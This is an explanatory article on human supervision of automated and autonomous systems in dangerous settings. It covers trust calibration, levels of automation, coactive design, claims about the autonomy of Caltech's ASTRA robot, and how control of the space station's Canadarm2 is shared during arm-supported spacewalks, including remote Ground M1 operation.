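# Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments, and the Trust It Depends On

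## What human oversight of automated systems means in dangerous places

Human oversight of an automated system means watching a machine that does part of a job by itself, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. People do this work in spacecraft, mines, nuclear plants and disaster zones, sometimes beside the machine and sometimes far away. Most research on the subject belongs to human factors, the study of how well people and equipment work together.

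A spacewalk can be an extreme case of this arrangement, because an astronaut riding a robot arm has no controls. A NASA (2026) photograph shows the astronaut Jessica Meir working outside the International Space Station on 1 September 2026, attached to a foot restraint at the end of the station's robot arm, Canadarm2. *Maneuvering Spacewalkers via Ground Control* (Lucier, Chen and Bauer, 2025) explains that one crewmate inside the station normally commands the arm while another checks the commands and watches the clearances. If a fault stops the arm in a bad position, the rider can be left beyond the reach of any structure. The last resort is to get out of the restraint and climb down the arm, which is about 17 metres long.

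One such fault occurred on 27 May 2026, when the Canadarm2 robotic arm drew more motor current than normal and failed to move as expected during routine operations (FOX 9, *ISS spacewalk*, 2026). Spacewalkers removed the faulty wrist joint on 30 June and fitted a new one (NASA, *Spacewalkers Continuing Canadarm2 Robotic Arm Repairs*, 2026).

### Automation, autonomy and supervision

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person could otherwise perform. For example, when an operator enters a destination for Canadarm2, the arm's software moves all the joints together to reach it. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and treats automation as one of its building blocks. Calling a system autonomous means little without specifying the task and conditions. Fong (2018),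 in *Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of the Curiosity rover on Mars, which drives from point to point using stereo vision and its own path planning. Its autonomy covers that driving but not deciding the mission's purpose.

Many systems that people call autonomous run pre-programmed sequences. Fong, formerly NASA's senior scientist for autonomous systems, notes that most robotic space missions rely on automation, in which commands run at a set time, in a set order or after a set event. Findings about people who supervise scripted machines do not necessarily apply to machines that have learned their behaviour. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that the checks engineers developed for rule-based spacecraft are insufficient for a neural network that has learned to steer by trial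 and error in simulation.

A trained network is hard to oversee because no engineer wrote its rules, its reasons are hard to read, and its behaviour in a new situation is hard to predict, even though it typically gives the same output for the same input. The operator of Canadarm2 follows a written procedure that lists every command and the motion each one should produce, so a wrong movement is easy to notice. Someone watching a learned controller has less to compare its movements against. Findings about human attention probably apply to learned systems better than findings about how machines fail, but that is a guess until somebody tests it on the system in question.

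The crewmate's job is usually called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors a machine that carries them out, and intervenes when needed. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) place a computer between the person and the process. The computer senses and acts on the world directly, and the person adjusts it from time to time. They also recognized that supervisory control relieves the operator of manual steering but still depends on the operator's decisions and suffers from errors in them.

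A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Operating the arm involves all six. Flight controllers plan its path before the spacewalk, the operator enters the destination and watches the movement, and if the arm halts, someone has to work out why and intervene. Learning can be slow and dangerous. NASA changed its planning for these rides after a spacewalk in which water built up inside an astronaut's helmet.

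A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs a human command before it acts, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself and the person can stop it. A single movement of a robotic arm can involve both, since the arm waits for a command to start and the operator then watches, ready to stop it. In some modes the arm also stops itself if its motion surges or strays from the programmed path. Some machines can take control from the person. War on the Rocks describes systems in military aircraft that can do this when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

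Practitioners use these terms more loosely. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals. One said that if a system needed to abort, "then a human can get in the loop". In the stricter usage, that human starts out on the loop or only on call.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system or crew can wait without the danger increasing. Late in the September spacewalk, Meir's partner, Sophie Adenot, lost mobility in the left shoulder of her suit. Mission Control told her to stay where she was until Meir could follow her back to the airlock (Pearlman, 2026, *Two astronauts replace ISS camera and docking aid on 6th-ever all-female spacewalk*). Adenot could wait safely with a stiff joint, but the astronaut with water in the helmet could not, and that spacewalk ended early and quickly.

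### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether a supervisor steps in depends partly on what they believe about the machine. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to harm. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs, and reliance is the act of leaving the task to it.

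Trust and reliance can easily differ. An astronaut on the tip of the robotic arm relies on it completely, whether or not she trusts it. An operator may trust an automatic mode but still work by hand because switching the mode on would take more time than the job allows. Lee and See give that as one of several reasons why trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Heavy use of a system is therefore poor evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should.

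Setting reliance against the system's actual performance gives four cases.

| | The operator leaves the task to the system | The operator takes the task back or refuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is reliable for this task** | Warranted reliance | Unwarranted disuse: some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers |
| **The system is unreliable for this task** | Over-reliance: the crew of the *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system | Warranted intervention |

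Both examples come from Lee and See. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The equipment failure alone was enough to move the ship from the top row of the table to the bottom one, because it made habits that had been reasonable dangerous. "Reliable" in the table therefore has to mean reliable for the current task at the current moment, which a good long-run record cannot establish.

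Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors their standard names. They call over-reliance *misuse*, and say it leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation, and they find that false alarms often cause it. Refusing a system is an error only if the system would have done the job well enough, which is why the table says "unwarranted". Parasuraman and Riley also describe a design failure, in which designers automate whatever they can and the operator's role is simply whatever is left over.

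Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research has found operators often both under-use automated aids and rely on them too much. Trying to correct one error can encourage the other. Repeated warnings not to depend on a machine may lead people to switch off a good one, which in a dangerous place can mean more hours of manual work exposed to the hazard. Designers want calibrated trust, which matches the system's trustworthiness for the task and conditions at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

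### What hazardous settings change

Much automation can simply be switched off when something goes wrong, but sometimes stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a rider out of reach of the station. One of the professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described a company that let humans abort its spacecraft's operations to increase trust in the system, although an abort "at the wrong time could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk". Another did not want operators taking control and using up all the propellant. The five interviews, mostly with people in project management or executive posts, cannot establish how often operators make things worse, but they do show that some builders regard the human stop command as a hazard they must design for.

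Crews in deep space are also far from help. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) gives the one-way signal delay as 1.3 seconds for the Moon and 22 minutes for Mars at its farthest. A Mars crew could therefore wait 44 minutes for an answer, plus the time people on Earth need to work it out. Today's crews rely on a large control centre for diagnosis and advice in near real time. The crew of four that Wu and Vera describe would need to do much of that work themselves. Latency, the delay between an event or command and its arrival at the other end of a link, already matters in Earth orbit, where ground operators of the station's arm also have to cope with interruptions in the connection.

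No one involved in an operation has all the information about it. When the arm is in use, the ground team has more detailed telemetry and more accurate computer models than the operator on board, while the rider can see nearby structure that a camera may miss. The problem is worse with distant machines, which may send home only a fraction of their sensor data because their communication links are limited. One interviewee in the study by Smith and colleagues said that a designer has to ask when the human will have more information and when the machine will. The answer may change during a single operation.

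The worst failures are too rare to learn about from ordinary experience. Pearlman counts 284 spacewalks in support of the station up to 1 September 2026. If a fault had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on each spacewalk, independently of the others, the chance that it would not yet have appeared is 0.999 to the power of 284, or about 75 per cent. Even after 284 spacewalks without the fault, there could still be a risk that no one would knowingly ignore. Wu and Vera found that existing intelligent tools can solve only problems similar to those that have occurred before, so people must handle the unfamiliar ones, which they have not seen before either.

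Sharing records helps a little, and *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* calls for more thorough documentation of anomalies in space operations. New kinds of control also face what Hobbs and colleagues describe as a "trust gap," in which operators will not trust systems that have had too little testing, so those systems get few chances to be tested.

Finally, the person at risk may not be the person in control. The rider on the arm can call for it to stop, but someone else has to send the command. Her safety depends on that person's attention as well as on the machine, so she has to trust both, and confidence in one is little reason for confidence in the other. In remote work, a driver who operates a mine vehicle from a control room may be in no danger, while a colleague on foot near the vehicle is.

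### Three conditions for effective oversight

A human supervisor can prevent harm only if they can see the problem, have the authority and means to act, and have time to act. An organisation can easily meet only two of these conditions and still believe it has provided oversight.

*Seeing the problem* takes more than an accurate display. Researchers use the term situation awareness for noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had control of their ship and a day in which to act, but they did not recognise that it was off course. The badly timed abort is a failure of anticipation, because the person notices a fault and has a working control but misjudges what using it will do.

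Oversight requires both the authority to intervene and the means to do so, held by one person or by people who can reach each other quickly. The spacewalker has full authority to call a halt but no switch. The arm's operator has the switch, and ground controllers can override the operator by commanding the arm directly. This arrangement depends on the radio working. By contrast, one professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues recalled a mission that gave astronauts tasks so that they "felt involved", although the builders did not think the system needed them. There may be good reasons to do that on a long flight, but it does not by itself make the astronauts a safeguard.

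The first condition that distance removes is *time*. Another interviewee described a mission with a communication lag of an hour or more and operations lasting only a few minutes, so any correction from Earth would arrive after the event. Even with perfect data and full authority to intervene, the controllers could not act in time. People control such a mission beforehand, through the goals and limits they give the machine.

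Improving one condition can also weaken another. When Lucier and colleagues worked out how ground controllers might move a spacewalker on the arm, they chose a lower maximum speed so that an operator working through a delay would have more time to notice a wrong movement and react. But NASA requires that crews be able to return a rider to the station's structure and free them from the arm within fifteen minutes, and a slower trip back uses up more of that time.

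## How tasks and authority are divided between people and machines

Before anyone can supervise a machine, a designer must choose which parts of the job it will do and which decisions to leave to people. Engineers call this function allocation. Researchers have proposed several schemes for it since the 1950s, and the later ones mostly address something the earlier ones left out.

### Comparing abilities

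The oldest scheme still in common use is a list comparing people with the machines of the day. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. People seemed better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could divide a job into tasks and assign each to whichever did it better.

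Parts of the 1951 list are out of date. Computers now store far more than any person remembers, and they can recognise many patterns that only people could recognise then. But updating the list would not be enough, because the choice between person and machine often depends on more than which is generally better at the task. Slow or limited links with Earth mean that some decisions must be made on board, regardless of who would make them better. Professionals interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that people have to do some other work because onboard computers are too weak.

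### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list also encourages designers to give each function entirely to either people or machines, although many real arrangements fall in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described these arrangements with a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines. The table paraphrases a shorter version of the scale that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000.

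| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
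| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

The boundary between being in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is distracted, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator cannot prevent an action and can at most learn about it afterwards.

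The scale therefore measures two things. The lower levels differ in who chooses and who acts, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the machine tells the person afterward. A machine that acts first and reports everything could be easier to oversee than one that asks permission without giving any supporting information, even though the first machine is two levels higher.

### Four stages, each with its own level

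A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

Suppose a rover is carrying tools behind a suited astronaut on the Moon while a crewmate supervises it from the habitat. A boulder lies in the rover's path, and the easiest way around it passes close to the astronaut.

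1. *Gathering information.* The rover's cameras and laser rangefinder scan the ground. The crewmate could aim them by hand, or the rover could choose where to look.
2. *Analysing it.* Someone or something has to tell a boulder from a shadow, estimate its size, and work out where the astronaut will be in a few seconds.
3. *Deciding.* The rover can stop, pass on the left or pass on the right. The crewmate could choose, approve a suggestion, or leave the choice to the software.
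4. *Acting.* The crewmate steers and brakes, or the rover does.

Now score the automation at each stage from 1 (none) to 10 (complete) for two possible designs.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 8: the rover scans by itself | 2: the crewmate aims the cameras |
| Analysing it | 8: the rover marks obstacles on a map | 2: the crewmate marks them |
| Deciding | 2: the crewmate picks the route | 8: the rover picks the route |
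| Acting | 2: the crewmate drives | 8: the rover drives |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Both designs average 5, but they give the crewmate different jobs. In design A, she drives the rover using a map of the rocks it has detected. If the rover misses a rock, she may miss it too, because having the map gives her a reason to stop searching, but she is already at the controls. In design B, she marks the rocks and then watches the rover drive. The rover may choose a path too close to the astronaut, and she then has to notice this and interrupt the rover while it is moving. The two jobs need different training and displays. Averaging the levels is also unsound because they are only ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 7 to 8.

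Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers pick a provisional level of automation for each stage rather than averaging. Designers would then check each level, first for its likely effects on the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, and then for the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For air traffic control, they favoured a good deal of automation in gathering and analysing information. For high-risk decisions, they would let the computer suggest an option but not carry it out. By that advice, design B seems the wrong way round for a rover working beside a person.

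### New work and hidden dependence

Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to dividing tasks by what people and machines each do better in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on a nickname for Fitts's list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that handing a task to a machine changes the person's remaining work and adds new work, rather than simply removing a task.

When the crewmate drives the rover by hand, for example, she does not need to know what its software has detected, which mode it is in or which way it is about to turn. Once the software takes over the steering, she needs to know all three. The astronaut outside also has a new task, which is to keep out of the way of a vehicle that neither woman is steering. These new demands are not on a list of the original driving tasks, so a designer who divides up that list will not assign them to anyone. Dekker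 and Woods thought that designers should spend less effort on who does what and more on how people and machines will work together.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made a related complaint about levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They distinguished two meanings of autonomy, being able to do something without help and being free to do it without permission. A rover might have plenty of one and little of the other, so a single scale cannot rank it. They also argued that levels draw attention to the machine alone and away from how people and machines depend on each other.

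Two rovers can both be at level 5 on the scale but give a crewmate different information. For example, both might propose to pass a boulder on the left and wait for her to approve. She can judge whether to approve if the rover shows her the boulder, the planned path and the astronaut's position, but not if it shows only "Pass left?" and a button.

A system can be classified as high in both machine autonomy and human involvement, although the scale can also suggest that one must fall as the other rises. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still sorts systems into low, medium and high autonomy, but it rates partnerships between people and autonomous agents as high in both. This classification is not based on measurements.

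### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this criticism into a method in *Coactive Design*. Designers break a job into steps and ask of each one whether each partner can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. They then ask whether help from another partner is essential, would make the step more reliable, would make it more efficient, or is impossible. Wherever one partner may depend on another, the design has to support three things:

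- *Observability*: each partner can see the relevant state of the other and of the task.
- *Predictability*: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does.

Applied to the rover, the method produces a list of things to build. The table covers only what the supervising crewmate needs.

| Step | What she must observe | What she must predict | What she must be able to direct |
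|---|---|---|---|
| Find the obstacle | Which objects the rover has detected | Where its sensors are blind | Its attention, by marking a rock it missed |
| Assess it | How the rover has classified the object, and how uncertain the result is | Which conditions cause errors, such as deep shadow | The classification, by correcting it |
| Choose a route | The intended path, before the rover moves | How it will respond if the astronaut moves | The choice, by rejecting it or drawing another path |
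| Drive round | The rover's actual motion and distance from the astronaut | How far it travels before it stops | The motion, by stopping it |

The rover also needs data on the astronaut's position, some estimate of what she will do next, and a way to warn her. It may need all of this even if it can do every step by itself, because the astronaut has to work around it.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams operated simulated robots on disaster-response tasks, and their team came first. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because it is a single win and the team's programmers, control of the simulated robot and practice may have mattered as much.

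The method also takes work, because analysts must answer three questions for each directed pair of partners at each step. With *s* steps and *k* partners, there are *k*(*k* − 1) directed pairs and 3*sk*(*k* − 1) questions. Four steps with one rover and one person give 24 questions. Adding the astronaut outside gives 72, and adding a flight controller on Earth gives 144. Many of the answers will be trivial, but analysts still have to determine which ones.

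### Why levels survive

This is one reason to keep levels as a design aid. With them, an engineer can describe a rough arrangement in a few words, compare it with alternatives, and discard the bad ones before filling in 144 boxes. Endsley (2018), one of the main researchers on situation awareness, defended levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Designers have to decide how much of a task to automate whether or not they like the vocabulary, and research on levels gives them some evidence about the effects.

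Levels also help in introducing a system gradually. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues planned to fly a new technology mostly under human control, then use the data from that mission to develop more autonomous functions for later ones. "More autonomous" is vague but clear enough for planning a sequence of missions.

A level is much less useful as an engineering requirement, since nobody can test whether a rover "is level 5" without a longer description of what it must do. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six broad categories. Its starting framework leaves out levels because they describe kinds of collaboration rather than concrete requirements. Only two of the categories deal mainly with control and authority. The others cover shared information, decision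 support, safety, and performance monitoring. The scheme could classify 412 of a further 448 requirements (92 per cent). The categories do not rank requirements by importance, but they do suggest that engineers already specify much of the coordination work that Dekker and Woods said function allocation neglects.

Broad arrangements can also be compared in experiments. In *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023) tested three of them with 27 participants, who worked through electronic procedures in a simulated planetary habitat. In manual work, the participants performed every action themselves. In shared work, the software performed some actions within a procedure and the participants did the rest. In supervised work, the software performed the actions while the participants watched over it.

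The researchers expected automation to reduce both workload and situation awareness. Workload did fall. On the Bedford scale, a standard self-rating, participants rated manual work as the most demanding, then shared work, then supervised work. But situation awareness, measured by the speed and accuracy of their answers to questions about the situation, did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Of the 27 participants, 25 (93 per cent) preferred some form of automation, with 15 (56 per cent) choosing shared work and ten choosing to supervise. The other two preferred to do everything by hand.

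This is good evidence that automating procedures can make the work feel lighter, but weaker evidence that it leaves awareness unharmed, because a study of 27 people can easily miss a moderate difference. Answering questions about a habitat is also easier than noticing an unexpected failure after months of uneventful work, and the drawbacks of higher automation tend to appear during failures. Most participants did not choose the arrangement they found least demanding. They may have preferred shared work because performing some of the steps kept them involved.

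### How autonomous was ASTRA?

The stages also help in checking claims about autonomy. Caltech (2026) announced on 5 November that its robot, ASTRA (Autonomous In-Space Tensioned Reflector Assembly), had built a structure in space, and described the work as autonomous assembly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the robot. *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* reports that Sergio Pellegrino, who led the project, called it the first time "that a structure has been autonomously constructed in space".

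Before the launch, IMPO's *Autonomous Robots to Build Assemblies in Space Like Tinkertoys* reported a plan to run the experiment without "any human engagement once in orbit". The robot would build a circular frame 1.4 metres across, of a kind that could support an antenna. DARPA wanted to know whether the assembly technique worked in space, so the frame would carry a substitute for antenna mesh and no working electronics.

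ASTRA reached orbit on 30 March 2026 with two sections of an antenna frame already assembled, and built a third from loose parts. A complete antenna would need 11 sections. The Brighter Side of News' *Caltech ASTRA robot assembles a structure in orbit for the first time* describes how a manipulator moving along three straight axes took tubes and joints from motorised dispensers, positioned them on a plate and joined them. On Earth, Charles Sommer, Alan Truong and Tara Venkatadri sent the commands, examined photographs to see how far each sequence had got, and decided what to try next. When something went wrong, the engineers reproduced the problem on a duplicate machine in the laboratory, tested a workaround there and sent it up.

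ASTRA automated the last of the four stages. Cameras in orbit gathered the pictures, but people analysed them and chose the next action. New Atlas' *A robot just built a structure in space for the first time* quotes Andrew Detor, who manages the DARPA programme, as saying, "There are no complicated robotics or advanced algorithms." DARPA's announcement, reproduced in Popular AI's *Caltech’s ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What’s next?* (2026), used both "autonomously" and "automated".

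ASTRA is better described as "automated" than "autonomous". It could fetch, place and join parts without anyone steering it, so it had some autonomy for those movements, though how much depends on how many of them a single command started. It did not have autonomy for building the frame, because it could not recover from its own problems. Reports that no astronaut took part are correct, but at least three people on the ground did. The mission therefore provides little evidence about whether a robot can be left to build things by itself.

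### Authority and responsibility

ASTRA's engineers had the authority to command the robot and would have had to explain any failure. But the authority to act and the responsibility for the outcome can belong to different parties. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) pointed out that when a machine has authority over a function and a person remains responsible for it, the person takes on the new task of monitoring the machine. Designers often forget to count that task when they calculate how much labour the automation saves.

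Mavridou and colleagues divide authority into the allocation of control, which changes from moment to moment, and the limits and human override, which stay fixed. The crewmate might hand the driving to the rover and take it back several times in an hour, while a rule that the rover must always obey a stop command stays in force.

The crewmate whose screen displays only "Pass left?" has the authority to refuse, and her approval goes into the record, so she appears to be responsible for what follows. But she cannot inspect the reasons for the suggestion. She could approve everything, which adds no protection, or refuse whenever she feels uneasy, but neither response depends on whether the route is safe. If she refuses out of unease, the rover will keep stopping for no good reason, and her colleagues will probably press her to approve more.

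A different crewmate might see the planned path clearly but be unable to stop the rover in time. If she sees that it will pass too close to the astronaut, she can only warn the astronaut over the radio. Making this crewmate responsible for the rover would be even stranger, since she would be answering for an event she foresaw but had no way to prevent.

Such people may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. This is unfair to the operator and bad for safety, because if an investigation stops at the operator, nobody has much reason to change the interface.

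The danger involved affects how large a gap in human control is tolerable. The Brighter Side of News reports that ASTRA's team had seven or eight contacts a day of about 15 minutes each, a total of 105 to 120 minutes, or 7 to 8 per cent of the day. (*A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* puts the total at only 15 minutes.) If the robot was moving outside those periods, nobody could have stopped it. For a small machine joining tubes with no one nearby, a failure would probably have meant a jammed part and a lost week. The same gap in control would be unacceptable for a rover beside an astronaut.

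Designers can correct the mismatch by giving the responsible person a view of the decision and a stop command that works in the time available. If neither is possible, responsibility should rest with the people who set the rover's speed, its minimum distance from the astronaut and the conditions for using it, because they were the last people who could change what it would do.

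## Who controls what during a spacewalk

When an astronaut rides the space station's robot arm during a spacewalk, the rider, two crewmates inside the station and a team on Earth share control of the arm. NASA calls a spacewalk an extravehicular activity (EVA), and it calls a spacewalk that uses the arm an arm-supported EVA.

The astronaut riding on the end of the Space Shuttle's arm was the person at risk but could not drive it, largely for practical reasons. Early designers proposed a large platform with controls for the rider, but Lucier and colleagues explain that it was too heavy and bulky, and took too long to set up and stow. A 1974 study for NASA recommended against having astronauts work from the end of the arm at all, partly because moving a robot and a person around the cramped payload bay seemed unsafe. NASA still went ahead in 1984, using a simple foot restraint and having crewmates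 indoors drive the arm.

### Four astronauts and a control room

The crewmate who commands the arm has the title M1, and the one who checks has the title M2.

| Person | Main job | What they can do about a wrong movement |
|---|---|---|
| Rider, on the end of the arm | Asks for small movements and does the repair | Call for a stop |
| Second spacewalker | Works elsewhere on the same task | Warn the others by radio |
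| M1, inside the station | Commands the arm | Stop it |
| M2, beside M1 | Reads out the procedure, handles the radio, points the cameras and verifies M1's actions | Alert M1 |
| Robotics flight controllers on Earth | Plan the movements and watch the arm's data | Call for a stop, or command the arm themselves |

An arm-supported EVA therefore normally takes four trained astronauts. The Courier News' *A first spacewalk in the books* (2026) describes one on 29 October 2026, when Anil Menon used the arm as a work platform and Joshua Kutryk worked with him outside. Luke Delaney operated the arm from inside with support from Jessica Watkins, apparently as M1 and M2. Flight controllers in Houston and in Longueuil, Quebec, monitored the work.

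M2 is well placed to catch a slip, such as M1 skipping a line or selecting the wrong mode. But M1 and M2 follow the same written procedure, so M2 is less likely to notice errors in the procedure itself. NASA tries to remove those errors beforehand. Several certified flight controllers check each planned path on a computer model of the station, measuring the gaps between the rider, the arm and the structure.

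If only three trained astronauts are aboard, two go outside and the third becomes M1. A flight controller or an astronaut in Mission Control can then do M2's job over the radio, and this has worked many times. Checking was easier to move to Earth than driving, probably because a check is still useful if it arrives a few seconds late.

### Moving a rider 30 centimetres

M1 makes long movements between worksites by entering a destination that the planners have already checked. At the worksite, though, the rider often needs to be a little closer to a bolt or at a better angle to a connector. NASA calls these improvised adjustments Ground Control Approach, or GCA, a confusing name because the person driving is usually on board. One adjustment goes like this:

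1. The person who has been talking the spacewalkers through their task hands the radio to M2.
2. M1 puts the arm into manual mode, and M2 tells the rider that M1 is ready.
3. The rider asks for a direction and a distance, such as "30 cm starboard", and the crew inside read the request back.
4. M1 pushes a hand controller in that direction and holds it there until the rider has moved the distance.
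5. M1 confirms that the arm has stopped, and M2 tells the rider. They repeat the request and the movement as often as necessary.
6. The rider says "GCA complete". M1 leaves manual mode, so that an accidental input cannot move the arm, and M2 hands the radio back.

Each request normally covers one turn or one slide, usually of no more than 50 centimetres. That makes the work slow, but everyone knows what the next movement should look like. The set phrases also distinguish the station's directions ("starboard") from the rider's own ("body forward"). For a rider facing the back of the station, starboard is on the left.

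Anyone who sees a wrong movement can call "stop motion" or "all stop", depending on how serious and immediate the danger is.

The arm's automatic stop, which works only in some modes, catches different errors from the ones people catch. If the arm's motion suddenly surges, known as a runaway, the software will probably detect it before anyone can speak. But if M1 mishears the rider and drives to port instead of starboard, the arm is moving as commanded, so a check that compares its motion with the command finds nothing wrong. Only someone who knows what the rider asked for can catch that error, which is why the read-back comes before the movement.

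### Fifteen minutes to get back

After the 2013 helmet flooding, NASA introduced a fifteen-minute limit on getting a rider back to the structure and off the arm. Lucier and colleagues trace the limit to two averages: at least seven minutes to return the arm, and another eight to get the rider out of the foot restraint, with small adjustments of the arm.

Those two figures add up to the whole fifteen minutes, so the rule leaves no extra time for a slow start. It mainly limits planning. If a position on the arm would be too far away, the astronaut may have to climb across the station by hand instead of riding the arm.

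NASA also began to require a rescue plan for each arm-supported EVA. Flight controllers write out the quickest way back from every planned position and from every movement between positions. In an emergency, M1 looks up the right entry and follows it, so nobody has to work out a path under pressure, and the crew and the ground already agree on what the arm will do next.

A rescue plan depends on the arm being able to move. The arm has duplicate motors, power supplies, data links and computers, and the crew set these up before the spacewalk so that they can switch to the backups quickly. If the arm loses all electrical drive, a spacewalker can turn its shoulder joints one at a time with a powered wrench. This method is slow, works only on the shoulder joints, and cannot free a mechanical jam.

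The joint that failed in May 2026 was in the robot arm's wrist. CBS News' *Spacewalkers successfully replace broken "wrist" joint in space station's robot arm* reports that NASA and Canadian specialists reviewed the arm's data in detail before deciding that the joint had failed. An astronaut stranded on the arm could not wait for such a review, so someone would have to try the backup systems first and diagnose the failure later.

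### Driving the arm from Earth

Before SpaceX's Crew-1 mission in 2020, the station often had too few trained astronauts for an arm-supported EVA. NASA managers worried that something vital would break outside when nobody aboard could serve as M1, so in 2018 and 2019 they asked for a way to control the arm from Earth while it carried a spacewalker. This led to Ground M1. NASA would use it only for an urgent repair with no trained operator aboard, when the alternative would be a repair without the arm or no repair at all.

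Operators on the ground cannot move the arm with hand controllers. On board, the arm responds to a push almost at once, and M1 lets go when the rider is in the right place. Over a delayed link, a ground operator would see where the rider had been a moment earlier and let go too late. If the connection dropped during a push, the operator would lose control of the movement.

The controllers type a destination instead, in one of two modes. In joint mode they give a final angle for each joint. All the joints start and stop together, and the one with the farthest to turn sets the duration. For example, if the shoulder must turn 60 degrees and the wrist 15, and the operator allows at most 1 degree per second, the movement takes 60 seconds and the wrist turns at a quarter of a degree per second. The rider travels along a curve that a computer can predict but a person would struggle to picture. Operators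 use this mode for long movements planned in advance.

The other mode moves the rider in a straight line. The operator specifies the rider's final position and orientation with three numbers each, and the software calculates the joint angles. The arm has seven joints, one more than six numbers can determine, so its elbow could move while the rider stayed still. Locking one shoulder joint prevents this and makes the arm's motion predictable.

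A controller can use the straight-line mode to carry out a request such as "30 cm starboard". At first this meant working out all six numbers for every small adjustment. The developers then wrote the M1 Tool, a program in which the operator types only the change, such as +30 centimetres along one axis or a turn of −10 degrees. Before anything moves, a computer model shows where the arm and the rider will end up. The operator can check the direction, look for a collision at the destination, and suggest a better position to the rider. The rider still has to look around, because errors in the model would make the preview wrong.

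| | M1 aboard the station | Ground M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments | Holds a hand controller until the rider is in place | Types a distance, checks the preview, then sends the command |
| Speed | Often below the maximum, because astronauts rarely push the controller all the way | Up to the set maximum, which NASA lowers for this reason among others |
| A call to stop | M1 responds almost at once | The response comes late, or not at all if the link is down |
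| People | Two aboard, with controllers watching | Five on the ground, with backup from someone aboard |

NASA also advises making several small movements rather than one large one. Each extra command is another chance to type the wrong direction. If the chance of a mistake were one in a thousand per command, using three commands instead of one would raise the risk from 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But a mistaken movement of 20 centimetres is less likely to hit something than one of 60, and the arm has less distance left to cover if the link drops. The developers judged small movements safer overall, though they give no figures.

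Ground M1 still depends on people in orbit. A crew member listens to the radio and can make the arm safe if the ground is slow to answer an "all stop". Someone aboard also serves as M-Rescue, with basic training in the days before the spacewalk and a step-by-step procedure for bringing the rider back. The procedure can depart from NASA's usual format where that would help a beginner. M-Rescue may have little or no help from the ground, since a broken link is one of the main reasons a rescue would be needed.

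### Slower is safer until someone needs rescuing

The lower speed limit for Ground M1 makes any impact gentler as well as giving controllers time to react, but it lengthens a rescue. If the return takes seven minutes at the usual speed, and the arm moves at a fraction *f* of that speed, the time needed to get the rider off is

7/*f* + 8 minutes.

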